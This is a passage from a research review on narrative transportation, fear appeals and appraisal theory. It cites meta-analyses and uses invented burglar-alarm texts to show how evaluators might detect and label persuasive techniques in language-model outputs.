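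It's less clear that stories persuade better than plain information. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with equivalent content, and no statistically significant difference for any type of outcome. For attitudes, their best estimate favoured stories by 0.44 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 1.43, which is too wide to show which format works better. They suggest the main advantage of stories may be that more people choose to watch them.

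The answer may also depend on the outcome. Green and Appel cite a 2015 meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, in which statistical evidence had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narrative evidence had more influence on intentions. The meta-analysis explains this by arguing that beliefs and attitudes relate mainly to thinking and intentions more to feeling. If so, text N might do more to convince a parent that alarms are useful, and text S more to make the parent plan to buy one.

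Green and Appel cite a 2014 meta-analysis of 76 articles, which found that people who were more absorbed in a story had beliefs, attitudes and intentions more consistent with it. The correlation was 0.26 for beliefs, 0.44 for attitudes and 0.31 for intentions. The correlation for attitudes is more than twice as large as Braddock and Dillard's estimate for exposure to a story. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a gap like this if absorption partly reflects what the reader was already like.

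### Whether absorption causes the change

Most studies of transportation give everyone the same story, ask how absorbed they were, and check whether the more absorbed people agree with it more. This design can't rule out that people who already agreed with the story were more easily absorbed. Green and Appel describe an experiment in which people who believed in good luck were more absorbed in an advertisement featuring a lottery win, at least when nothing distracted them. An evaluator who saw only the answers given after the advertisement could easily conclude that the advertisement had caused beliefs these people already held.

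In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green (2004) found that readers with relevant experience, such as having gay friends or relatives or knowing about American fraternities, were more transported into a story on those themes. But transportation also correlated with story-consistent beliefs among readers without that experience, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the link between transportation and belief.

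Green and Brock checked for prior agreement by measuring 50 students' beliefs five to nine weeks before they read "Murder at the Mall". Those beliefs didn't significantly predict transportation, but transportation predicted how much the students' beliefs changed on two topics, psychiatric patients and whether the world is just. Measuring change is an improvement, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a modest relationship between earlier beliefs and transportation.

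Some people are also more easily absorbed than others, whatever the story. Green and Appel report that two questionnaires about this tendency together accounted for 29.4% of the differences in how transported people were by excerpts from a novel. If easily absorbed people are also more suggestible, or read more carefully, transportation could correlate with belief without causing it.

Experiments that deliberately change transportation at least partly avoid these problems. The most direct method is distraction. Hamby and colleagues, whose study Green and Appel describe, displayed a string of numbers at the bottom of the screen and had some readers count how often one of them appeared. Counting throughout the session lowered transportation, but counting only after the story ended didn't. In another experiment, pop-up messages on the screen and noise from other people's videos also lowered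 transportation.

Lowering transportation doesn't always weaken persuasion, though. In *Empowering Stories*, Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018) list several attempts to change transportation that either failed or succeeded without a matching effect on beliefs. The experiment with noise and pop-up messages is in the second group. The researchers conclude that no method reliably changes transportation while keeping everything else the same.

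One way to vary absorption without changing the text is to show people a review before the story, since a good review can make them more absorbed. One study did this using a story with a strong protagonist, and measured how much control readers felt they had over their own lives. The reviews affected this belief, and a mediation analysis indicated that they did so through transportation (absorption in the story) and identification with the protagonist. This is some of the better evidence that absorption causes belief change. But a good review might also make readers take the story's message more seriously, and because the reviews changed transportation and identification together, it's hard to say how much each contributed.

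Raising transportation above its normal level is harder than lowering it. Green and Appel conclude that instructions have not raised it, although another experiment in their review looks like an exception. People who practised forming images across several senses were more transported, and afterwards behaved more helpfully, than people who read for leisure. The practice may have had a stronger effect than a one-line instruction to imagine the scene would.

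These experiments make it likely that absorption contributes to belief change for some stories. They don't support using the correlations in the 2014 meta-analysis to estimate how much it contributes.

### Which parts of the theory hold up

The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. Feelings have the strongest correlation with transportation, 0.57 in the 2014 meta-analysis, but part of that correlation is built into the measure, because Green and Brock's transportation questionnaire asks people whether the story affected them emotionally.

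Reasonable evidence links absorption in a story to less counterarguing. Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis in which narratives provoked less resistance than other messages, including less counterarguing and less anger, even when their persuasive purpose was obvious. In the 2014 meta-analysis, people who were more transported had fewer critical thoughts, but the correlation was only −0.20, so many transported readers must still have been critical.

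Green and Appel point out that absorbed readers may also argue with a character without rejecting the story. A reader of a story about smoking might think that the smoker is being stupid, which criticizes the character but supports the story's message.

Readers absorbed in a story don't seem to leave the real world behind entirely. Green and Appel describe a study in which Tchernev and colleagues had people continuously report their attention and sense of presence during a story. The more transported people also thought more about themselves and the real world. Stories often remind people of their own experiences, and these memories can reinforce the message. Text S, for example, might remind a parent of an afternoon when their own child didn't answer the phone.

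Imagery is central to the transportation-imagery model, but researchers have seldom tested its role directly. Green and Brock's data offer little support for treating imagery as a separate cause, since only the full score consistently predicted beliefs, and the questions about imagery, attention or emotion did not on their own.

Readers who were more transported consistently liked Katie more. But in Green and Brock's tests, liking the characters explained the link between transportation and beliefs for only one of the four belief measures. Isberner and colleagues' results suggest that identification, in which readers temporarily take on a character's goals and perspective, may matter more than liking.

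Stories can also persuade in ways that depend little on transportation. In work that Green and Appel cite, people were more likely to accept a claim as true when it caused later events in the story than when it was incidental. The difference lasted for two weeks and didn't depend on how transported they were. An evaluator who measured only absorption would miss this kind of influence.

### Stories and vivid details

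Evidence that vivid information is more persuasive than dull information is mixed, so vividness alone may not explain why text S works. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found surprisingly little evidence that vividness affects people's judgements. In 1993 Frey and Eagly found that vivid wording can make a message less persuasive, apparently by distracting people from its meaning.

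The record may be mixed partly because the same vivid element can help one kind of message and hurt another. Green and Appel describe a study in which a more prominent picture made an advertisement more effective when the ad told a story but less effective when the ad listed the product's features. The study's researchers suggested that people process a story as a whole, so a relevant picture adds to it, whereas a picture beside a list competes with the items.

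Green and Appel adopt a definition of a story with three elements: characters, events that unfold over time, and causal links between those events. Vivid details alone do not make a story. If text S described the daughter's bag as red canvas with a broken zip, it would be more vivid but would give the reader nothing more to worry about. The bag matters because it suggests that she came home, which makes her silence alarming.

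Experiments on the order of events support this distinction. Several studies that Green and Appel cite found that randomly rearranging the parts of a story made it less transporting. But a deliberate departure from chronological order can make a story more transporting. Viewers found the films *Memento* and *Pulp Fiction* more transporting in their original, non-chronological form than when researchers recut them into chronological order.

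Ornate wording seems to matter less. In another experiment in the review, Koopman replaced as many metaphors as possible in a chapter of a literary novel with literal alternatives and found no effect on transportation. Also removing other stylistic devices, such as alliteration, had no effect on it either. These results suggest that plain wording like that of text S doesn't hinder absorption, although the original chapter did leave readers with more empathic understanding than the plainest version.

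Findings about long stories might not apply to text S, which is only a few sentences long, while "Murder at the Mall" is nine pages. But advertising research offers some evidence that short messages can be absorbing. Escalas, whose work Green and Appel describe, compared advertisements that encouraged people to imagine themselves using a pair of running shoes with advertisements that didn't. Those that did produced more transportation, which led to more favourable views of the brand. Text S also puts the reader in the scene, by starting with "You get home at six". Exemplars, which are individual cases used to illustrate a news report, such as one smoker who managed to quit, fall between a full story and a single detail. They may have very little plot, so findings about long stories don't automatically apply to them either.

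### Stories written by AI

Language models can write persuasive stories on request, and a few experiments have tested how absorbing they are. In *Can AI tell good stories?* (2024), Chu and Liu took human-written stories from earlier research and had ChatGPT write its own versions, using descriptions and materials from those studies. They also varied whether readers thought that a human or an AI had written a story, independently of who really had. The abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality* reproduces, gives these results for the ChatGPT versions compared with the human ones:

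| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Similar | Lower | Similar |
| Counterarguing | Lower | Similar | Lower |

The AI stories were worse at transporting people into the narrative in only one of the three experiments. Popular accounts are less favourable to them. The University of Florida's press release *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), for example, reports that the AI stories were worse at this.

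The results in the table fit poorly with a simple version of transportation theory, in which readers raise fewer objections because they are more absorbed. In Studies 1 and 3, readers raised fewer objections to the ChatGPT stories without being more absorbed in them. In Study 2, they were less absorbed but raised about as many objections. Chu and Liu suggest that ChatGPT's fluent and logically coherent writing made its stories more lifelike, which could reduce objections without increasing absorption. So if readers raise few objections to a model's story, this doesn't show that it absorbed them.

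Telling readers that an AI had written a story had a clearer effect. Chu and Liu found that it reduced transportation, increased counterarguing and made readers' beliefs less consistent with the story. In an earlier experiment with 325 people, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) also found that crediting a contemporary short story to an AI reduced transportation.

By contrast, labelling a story as fact or fiction made no reliable difference to transportation in any of Green and Brock's experiments, and usually none to beliefs. In an earlier study, a story about dropping out of high school influenced readers' beliefs about why students drop out, even when they were told the case wasn't typical. So if a chatbot presents text S as an invented example, that disclaimer may do little to reduce the text's effect. Knowing that a machine wrote the text may reduce it more, and most chatbot users already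 know this. But the findings on labels may not carry over to chatbots, because someone who has asked for advice is in a different position from someone judging a finished short story.

Chu and Liu's comparison may also be out of date. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and today's models may absorb readers better than the human authors did. The effect of the label depends on what people think of AI, which may have changed too.

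### What an evaluator can look for

Transportation, or absorption in a story, is a state of the reader, so an evaluator can't observe it in a model's output. The evaluator can flag features of the text that make it more likely, such as a character in trouble and events that lead to one another.

Fewer objections are a plausible sign of absorption, but Text S makes no claim about alarms until its last line, so readers have little to dispute in the scene itself. An evaluator would learn more by asking them for reasons not to buy the alarm and comparing their answers with those of people who read the version in which the daughter is doing homework. The two versions are equally plain and fluent, so if readers of the open-door version give fewer reasons, the difference is unlikely to come from the quality of the writing.

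A decline in objections could still be harmless, for instance if the alarm is a good product and the scene reminds people why they might want one. Krause and Rucker, cited by Green and Appel, found that stories tend to make people process arguments less, so a story may help when the facts are weak, while strong facts may do better on their own. An evaluator could therefore pair each version of the scene with either a reliable alarm or one that often fails, and state the failure rate plainly. Readers who are still weighing the facts should be much keener on the reliable alarm. If readers of the open-door scene are almost as willing to buy the unreliable one, the scene has probably impaired their judgement as well as moved them.

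## How fear appeals work

Text S describes a frightening situation and then recommends a product. Researchers use the term "fear appeal" for a message that presents a threat and recommends an action to avert it. They have tested fear appeals since the early 1950s, mostly for health campaigns. On average, fear appeals persuade people a little, but the effect depends on what people come to believe about the danger and the remedy. A more frightening message isn't reliably more persuasive.

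### From fear to beliefs about the remedy

Early theories treated fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that people want to end. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* (Demirtaş-Madran, 2021) summarises the psychologist Irving Janis's version. If a message frightens people and its advice seems to remove the danger, following the advice brings relief, and the relief rewards the change of attitude. If the advice doesn't seem to help, or the fear is too strong, people look for relief elsewhere, for example by ignoring the danger. Janis therefore expected moderate fear to persuade best, so a graph of persuasion against fear would look like an upside-down U.

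According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified three defences against fear appeals in 1953: people stopped paying attention, turned against the speaker, or avoided the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat.

Drive theories lost support in the 1970s. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, explain that experiments didn't show the upside-down U they predicted, and that people didn't seem to accept messages because their fear had gone down. In 1970 Leventhal proposed that a frightened person can deal with either the danger or the fear. A smoker could deal with the danger by quitting, or with the fear by refusing to think about cancer. But Leventhal didn't specify what determines which response a person has.

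Rogers's protection motivation theory, from 1975, moved the emphasis from the feeling of fear to what people believe. Four beliefs matter in it:

- severity: how bad the danger would be
- susceptibility: how likely it is to happen to oneself
- response efficacy: whether the recommended action works
- self-efficacy: whether one can carry it out

Allen and Witte credit this theory with explaining when fear appeals succeed, but not when and how they fail.

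### Witte's model

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte combined Rogers's four beliefs with Leventhal's two responses in the extended parallel process model. In this model, severity and susceptibility make up perceived threat, while response efficacy and self-efficacy make up perceived efficacy.

In this model, a reader judges the threat first. Someone in a tenth-floor flat with no back door might decide that text S has nothing to do with them and stop thinking about it. A parent in a house with a back door may find the threat serious and personal. That parent becomes afraid, and the fear gives them a reason to then judge the remedy.

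How the parent responds depends on perceived efficacy. If they believe that an alarm would work and that they could afford and install one, they think about the danger and probably follow the advice. Witte calls this danger control. If they doubt either point, removing the danger seems futile, so they try to remove the fear instead, which Witte calls fear control. They might deny the risk ("that doesn't happen on our street"), close the chat and think about something else, or resent the attempt to influence them ("they just want to sell me something"). Psychologists call this resentment reactance.

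In Witte's account, when a message leaves out the remedy, readers judge the remedy by their own experience and earlier beliefs. Most people probably already think that alarms do some good, so text S might lead some readers to buy one even though it gives no evidence that alarms work.

Witte also assumed that threat and efficacy multiply. If they do, raising either one has little effect on a reader who perceives almost none of the other. For example, making a message more frightening would have little effect on a reader who has no faith in the remedy.

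### Average effects

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, pooled the results of more than 100 articles and found that stronger fear appeals persuaded people more than weaker ones. The French version of the paper gives correlations of 0.14 for attitudes, 0.11 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour, which correspond to 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

Stronger fear appeals also provoked more defensive reactions (correlation 0.20), and people who reacted defensively were less likely to follow the advice (correlation −0.18). One frightening message can therefore persuade some readers and alienate others. Defensive reactions were more common when the message did less to support perceived efficacy. These results fit Witte's model, but the analysis didn't support the model's multiplication of threat by efficacy. Each made messages more persuasive, with no significant interaction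 between them.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, analysed 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. They compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. Across attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined, the average effect was 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, about 61% of people who received the fear appeal would score above the comparison group's average. The researchers found no sign that missing unpublished studies had inflated the estimate.

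The average hides a lot of variation. This table gives their estimates for different kinds of message and advice:

| Type of fear appeal | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Raised severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Raised susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
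| Raised severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Raised neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| Recommended a one-off action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Used written information | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 93 |
| Used pictures or video | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 73 |

In this analysis, an efficacy statement is any assurance that the advice works or that the reader can follow it. Fear appeals with an efficacy statement were about twice as effective as those without. Fear appeals were also more effective, by a similar margin, for one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated or buying an alarm, than for repeated ones, such as exercising or setting the alarm every night. The figures for written messages matter for language models because they give no reason to think that fear appeals need pictures. They don't show that writing works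 better, because the intervals for the two formats overlap.

These comparisons are between studies, and studies with efficacy statements may differ from the others in topic, audience or quality of writing. The gap between the intervals for messages with and without efficacy statements is also small. Experiments that vary the remedy within a single study are better evidence.

### Threat without a remedy

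Critics of fear appeals argue that a threat without a convincing remedy does nothing, or even backfires. The best-known critics are Peters, Ruiter and Kok, whose 2013 meta-analysis covered only behaviour. According to the summary in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013), they found that threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high. Witte and Allen had looked for this interaction and not found it. But the critics' evidence is thin. Their estimate of the overall effect of threat is based on only eight comparisons, and their estimate of the difference that efficacy made is based on six.

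The dispute continues. Kok and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2018, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) lists seven published responses.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' results support a weaker version of the criticism. They found that fear appeals without efficacy statements still had a positive effect on average, and they found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired. The critics have a better case on behaviour. Messages that raised only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that raised both severity and susceptibility had a clearly positive effect on behaviour (interval 0.24 to 0.63).

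*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) used 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants to separate the effect of telling people that the recommended action works (response efficacy) from the effect of telling them that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). The average effect of fear appeals on intentions and behaviour was 0.31 standard deviations. It was 0.35 for messages stating that the action works and 0.18 for messages with no information on this point. Assuring people that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without).

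They also looked at 19 comparisons, with 2,166 participants, from experiments that varied the information about the remedy in a frightening message. Positive information raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations compared with no information or discouraging information, more than twice the average effect of the fear appeals. Some of the difference must come from the discouraging versions, since telling people that the advice is useless should make a message less persuasive. Still, much of a successful fear appeal's effect may come from its information about the remedy.

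The finding on self-efficacy is less secure. Experimenters nearly always vary the two kinds of efficacy together, and Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study, by Wurtele and Maddux, that varied them independently. Its results, as Tannenbaum and colleagues report them, don't fit any of the theories. The threat had its largest effect on people who received no efficacy message (1.42) and none on people who received only the self-efficacy message (−0.11). Each of these comparisons had only 40 participants, so the pattern may be due to chance.

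Individual experiments also show how a threat could backfire when the remedy is missing. Smerecnik and Ruiter told some readers that using a condom can prevent HIV infection, and told others that infection is possible even with one. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, a more severe threat raised intentions by 0.76 standard deviations among the first group and lowered them by 0.19 among the second. Smalec and Klingle urged people to seek help for bulimia, telling some that asking for help would be easy and others that it would be hard. They measured behaviour, and a stronger threat raised reported help-seeking by 1.40 standard deviations among people told it would be easy and lowered it by 0.60 among those told it would be hard. Each of these comparisons involved 30 people or fewer, which is far too few to establish backfire, but the results are in the direction that Witte's model predicts.

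Adding a remedy to a fear appeal doesn't always help. Moussaoui and colleagues tested three versions of a Red Cross online course about smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise on 230 people in Mexico and Chile. One version gave only the health risks. The others added advice on how to change, either before or after the risks. The three groups didn't differ significantly in intention to change or perceived efficacy. Perhaps most people already know that giving up smoking is good for them. Because the advice didn't raise perceived efficacy, the experiment can't show whether raising it would have affected people's intention to change.

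### More fear, same behaviour

Carey and colleagues pooled 13 experiments on road safety messages, with 3,044 participants. The messages greatly increased fear (a correlation of 0.64, or about 1.7 standard deviations), but their effect on driving was close to zero (0.03, or about 0.06 standard deviations) and not statistically significant. The experiments measured driving by stated intentions, speed in a simulator or choices in a video test, which are relatively easy to change.

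This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because only four of the 13 experiments measured fear, and only two of those also measured a driving outcome. The large effect on fear and the tiny effect on driving therefore come mostly from different experiments.

Driving may also be an unusually hard topic for fear appeals. In five of the studies, people whose self-esteem depended on their driving reported stronger intentions to take risks after being reminded of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across topics, in messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. Their estimate was slightly negative (−0.11), but the interval, from −0.41 to 0.18, included zero.

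Some road safety messages do change intentions. In *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*, Hayashi, Foreman and colleagues (2019) showed students a one-minute film in which a driver answers a text message and is about to hit another car. Time stops while the driver apologises to the other driver, who has two young children in the car, and then the cars collide. Compared with students who watched a car commercial, these students expected more regret if they texted while driving and had weaker intentions to do it. The film resembles text S in relying on a scene. But the commercial had nothing to do with texting, so students who saw the crash could easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for, and the study did not measure how they drove afterwards.

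Research on vaccination has the same gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and vaccine uptake did not differ between the two groups.

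Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether stronger fear persuades more, as it should if fear itself does the persuading. In 21 samples where researchers had compared at least three levels of threat, the most frightening messages were no more persuasive than the moderate ones, with a difference of −0.05 standard deviations. Tannenbaum's team suggests that the benefit levels off once a message is moderately frightening. This is only a reasonable guess, because the interval, from −0.34 to 0.24, is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm.

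Researchers may also have dismissed Janis's curve too early. Bigsby and Albarracín point out that the evidence for a straight-line relationship comes from comparing different people. Recent studies that measured the same person's fear more than once found a curve. An evaluator who records a reader's fear only once, at the end of a conversation, couldn't detect this curve.

### How experimenters make a message frightening

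Experimenters often raise the threat by changing what the message says will happen and to whom. Tannenbaum and colleagues give the example of a study by Siero and colleagues, in which two versions of a breast cancer message stated that one woman in fourteen will develop the disease. The high-susceptibility version added, "You also run that risk!"

The versions that varied severity are even more useful here. In the more severe one, many women die of breast cancer, while most women with cancer of the uterus recover. In the milder one, doctors can cure a number of cases if they find breast cancer early, while most people with lung cancer die. Both versions contain "cancer" twice and "die" once, so a tool that counted those words would score them much the same, although they describe very different prospects for the reader.

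Allen and Witte found that attempts to make a threat seem more severe changed people's perceptions more than any other manipulation did (a correlation of 0.44), and they think the probable reason is vivid, often terrifying pictures. Many frightening messages must also contain more emotional words than their milder counterparts. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that a number of articles don't print the full messages, so nobody can count the emotional words in them. The average effects therefore don't show how much of the persuasion comes from the situation and how much from the wording.

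Tannenbaum and colleagues call the threat a message presents "depicted fear", to distinguish it from the fear people feel. Only 71 of their 248 samples had a measure of felt fear. In those, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation on average, but a threatening message can also fail to frighten. In *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, Hominski and Lin (2026) gave 440 students either facts about HPV (a virus that can cause cancer), facts followed by a threat, or facts followed by a threat and then hope. The three groups reported similar emotions, possibly because the facts alone were already worrying. The unvaccinated students in each group also had similar intentions to get vaccinated.

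A trial of interactive stories about alcohol shows that a message can contain every component of a fear appeal and still fail to make the danger seem personal. In *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* (Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022), students read a story as its main character. Over breakfast, the character sees a warning that heavy drinking can cause organ failure, with a frightening picture and a statement that drinking less helps. Later, at a party, the character has several chances to turn down a drink, and a self-efficacy message appears after the first refusal. A character who refuses gets home safely and learns that someone else has died.

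Some students made the choices themselves, and others read the same story without choosing. The story also presented organ failure either as an immediate result of one party or as the result of months of drinking. Engelbrecht and colleagues expected that making the choices would give students more confidence in their ability to limit their drinking (self-efficacy), but it didn't among the 123 students they analysed, out of 178 recruited. The timing of the threat didn't change the effect of choosing either. Students with more self-efficacy had stronger intentions to limit their drinking, but this correlation may have existed before they read the story.

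The trial randomised only the timing of the threat. The first 95 students made choices and the next 83 didn't. Every student read some version of the fear appeal, so the trial can't show whether the story worked better than no story.

The students' ratings help explain the null result. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the severity of organ failure at 6.3 on average, but their own susceptibility to it at only 2.8 and their fear at 3.1. Their self-efficacy was already 6.0, which left little room for the story to raise it.

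### The four components in the alarm texts

The same four components distinguish the alarm texts in a way that emotional words can't. The table also includes two variants of text S. One omits the last line, and the other adds two invented sentences before it: "Burglars leave when the alarm sounds. You can fit one yourself in an afternoon."

| Text | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy |
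|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Stated | Absent | Vague praise | Absent |
| S, scene only | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| S, with "Fit a monitored alarm" | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| S, longer version | Implied | Implied | Stated | Stated |
| N | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |

Text W calls burglary horrible and terrifying but gives the reader no reason to expect one. It calls the alarm "a wonderful relief" without explaining what the alarm does. Text N explains how the alarm works but never claims that a phone call from the control room stops burglars. Bigsby and Albarracín counted response efficacy as present only if the message explicitly linked the recommended action to a successful outcome. A strict coder applying that rule would mark response efficacy as absent in text N.

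The scene in text S implies a severe threat, since an intruder may be in the house with a child, and makes it personal by placing the reader at the door. This may well make a burglary feel likely, which isn't quite the same as showing that it is. Without its last line, the text offers no remedy and isn't a fear appeal by the usual definition. That line, "Fit a monitored alarm", recommends an action but gives no reason to think that an alarm works or that the reader could install one.

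A parent who thinks carefully about the scene might doubt that the alarm would help. The daughter was home first, so she may have switched it off when she came in, and then it wouldn't have gone off when someone else opened the back door. In Witte's model, this doubt could lead a frightened parent to avoid the subject instead of buying the alarm. The longer version of text S includes a promise that the alarm works and is easy to fit, which is meant to prevent that.

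### Labelling fear appeals in model outputs

A judge who had only the label "appeal to fear" would probably apply it to text W and to every version of text S. Yet Tannenbaum and colleagues' averages suggest that the longer version of text S should persuade more people than the version with only the sales line, a difference the single label can't record. This prediction applies averages from mostly health messages to invented texts, but it's easy to test. Threats without remedies might also help explain why appeals to fear were associated with less belief change in Akbulut and colleagues' conversations with Gemini, though they didn't test this.

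An evaluator could instead record each component separately and note whether the output states or only implies it. They would also need to check separately whether the threat or the promised remedy is exaggerated. People can apply parts of this scheme consistently. Bigsby and Albarracín's coders, who were looking for explicit statements, agreed very well about efficacy information (an average kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). For severity and susceptibility, Tannenbaum and colleagues coded whether the experimenters had made one message more threatening than another. Neither result shows that coders would agree about a threat as indirect as a child who doesn't answer.

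A fear score could also fall as a text becomes more persuasive. The two extra sentences in the longer version of text S are reassuring, so they would tend to lower a fear score that adjusts for length, and they might leave readers less afraid by the end, but they should make the text more persuasive. An evaluator who ranked outputs by how frightening they were could therefore rank the less persuasive version higher.

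A chatbot could also present the threat in one reply and the remedy several replies later, after the parent has asked what to do. A judge that labelled each reply separately would miss the complete fear appeal, because neither reply contains both parts.

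## Inferring emotion from the events a text describes

A coder who marks the threat in text S as "implied" has to infer it from an open door, a bag and a child who doesn't answer. Appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories, explains how people make this kind of inference. In these theories, an emotion follows from how a person appraises, or evaluates, an event, for example as unpleasant, sudden or uncontrollable.

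Recent language models can often infer the emotions of a person in a described event about as well as a human reader. But persuasion depends on the reader, and predicting what a particular reader will feel about the same text is much harder.

### From event to emotion

"The tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed away" both report a death, but the first probably expresses relief and the second sadness. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) use this pair in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* to show that an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event, not only on the kind of event.

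In 1985 the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth found that six kinds of evaluation could distinguish 15 emotions. Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues (2020), in *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*, summarise them:

- pleasantness
- certainty: how sure the person is about what is going on
- responsibility: whether the person or someone else brought the event about
- situational control: whether circumstances, rather than people, determine what happens
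- anticipated effort: how much physical or mental effort the event will demand
- attention: whether the event seems worth attending to

Fear, anger and sadness are all unpleasant, so the other evaluations have to distinguish them. In Smith and Ellsworth's results, angry people tended to hold someone else responsible, while sad people felt that circumstances were in control. Fear scored highest for uncertainty and effort among the seven emotions Hofmann and colleagues studied.

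Klaus Scherer, another psychologist, describes appraisal as a sequence. People first judge whether an event matters to them. They then consider what it means for their goals, whether they can cope with it, and whether it fits their own standards and those of society.

### Predicting appraisals from text

Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a driver who wrote "I am forced to drive off the road" about an incident in which one car overtook another. None of these words names fear, but the event is unpleasant, its outcome is uncertain, and the driver has to react to something another driver controls.

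Hofmann and colleagues used 1,001 short descriptions of events to teach a program to make such inferences. People had written them by completing sentences such as "I feel fear, when ...", so each writer's emotion was on record. Three annotators read the descriptions with the emotion hidden and answered seven yes-or-no questions about how the writer had probably seen the event. The majority answer counted. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for four of the seven emotions and the annotators' average agreement as a kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

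| The writer probably ... | Fear | Anger | Sadness | Guilt | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wanted to pay the event more attention | 90% | 90% | 85% | 38% | 0.31 |
| was certain about what was happening | 9% | 83% | 78% | 92% | 0.31 |
| had to make an effort | 85% | 42% | 62% | 25% | 0.32 |
| found the event pleasant | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.89 |
| was responsible | 30% | 6% | 5% | 93% | 0.63 |
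| was in control | 13% | 1% | 1% | 62% | 0.58 |
| thought nobody could have changed it | 46% | 3% | 68% | 8% | 0.37 |

Certainty is the best single sign of fear here, but it is one of the two questions the annotators agreed on least. They agreed very well on pleasantness, which barely distinguishes these four emotions.

Hofmann and colleagues then trained one neural network to predict the appraisals from a description and another to predict the emotion from the appraisals. They compared this pipeline with a network that predicted the emotion directly from the text. The results below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall with both misses and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 14.

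| Method | All seven emotions | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Text to emotion | 60 | 70 |
| Text to predicted appraisals to emotion | 48 | 55 |
| Annotators' appraisals to emotion, without the text | 66 | 78 |

Seven yes-or-no answers from a human annotator predicted the emotion better than the network did from the full text. This suggests that appraisals contain much of the relevant information, but it may show only that people understood the descriptions better than a 2020 network did. The annotators had read the text, so they may have recognised an event as frightening first and then answered the questions to match.

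The pipeline did worse than the direct method because the first network's mistakes carried over to the second. The first network scored 75 overall for appraisals, but some of that was easy to achieve. It scored 85 for certainty, while a program that always answered "certain" would have scored 86, because the annotators had given that answer for 761 of the 1,001 descriptions.

Still, the network that used the annotators' appraisals sometimes avoided the text-based network's errors. One writer described someone overtaking their car on a blind bend and nearly causing an accident, which is much like being forced off the road. The text-based network predicted fear, but the appraisal-based network correctly predicted the anger the writer had reported. The near miss was already over, which left less uncertainty, and there was someone to blame.

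### What a description leaves out

Annotators who didn't experience an event have to guess how the writer saw it. When one writer described their mother offering them curry, the annotators marked the event as pleasant, but the writer had felt disgust.

Troiano and colleagues reduced this problem by asking people to rate events they had lived through. Their corpus has 6,600 event descriptions, each rated by its writer on 21 appraisals, and other people tried to reconstruct the writers' ratings for some of the descriptions. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) describes ratings from the person who had the experience as the most accurate. In an example from Klinger's *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023), most readers thought that "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt" described something sad, but the writer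 was proud of it. Readers who inferred sadness also thought that the writer had little control, whereas pride goes with being in control.

Annotators agree more about appraisals when they know the emotion. Hofmann, Troiano and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic*, had two annotators rate appraisals for 210 of the event descriptions with the emotion hidden, and again six months later with the emotion shown. Average agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.68, and agreement on certainty rose from 0.43 to 0.71. They conclude that a description alone doesn't contain enough information for reliable annotation.

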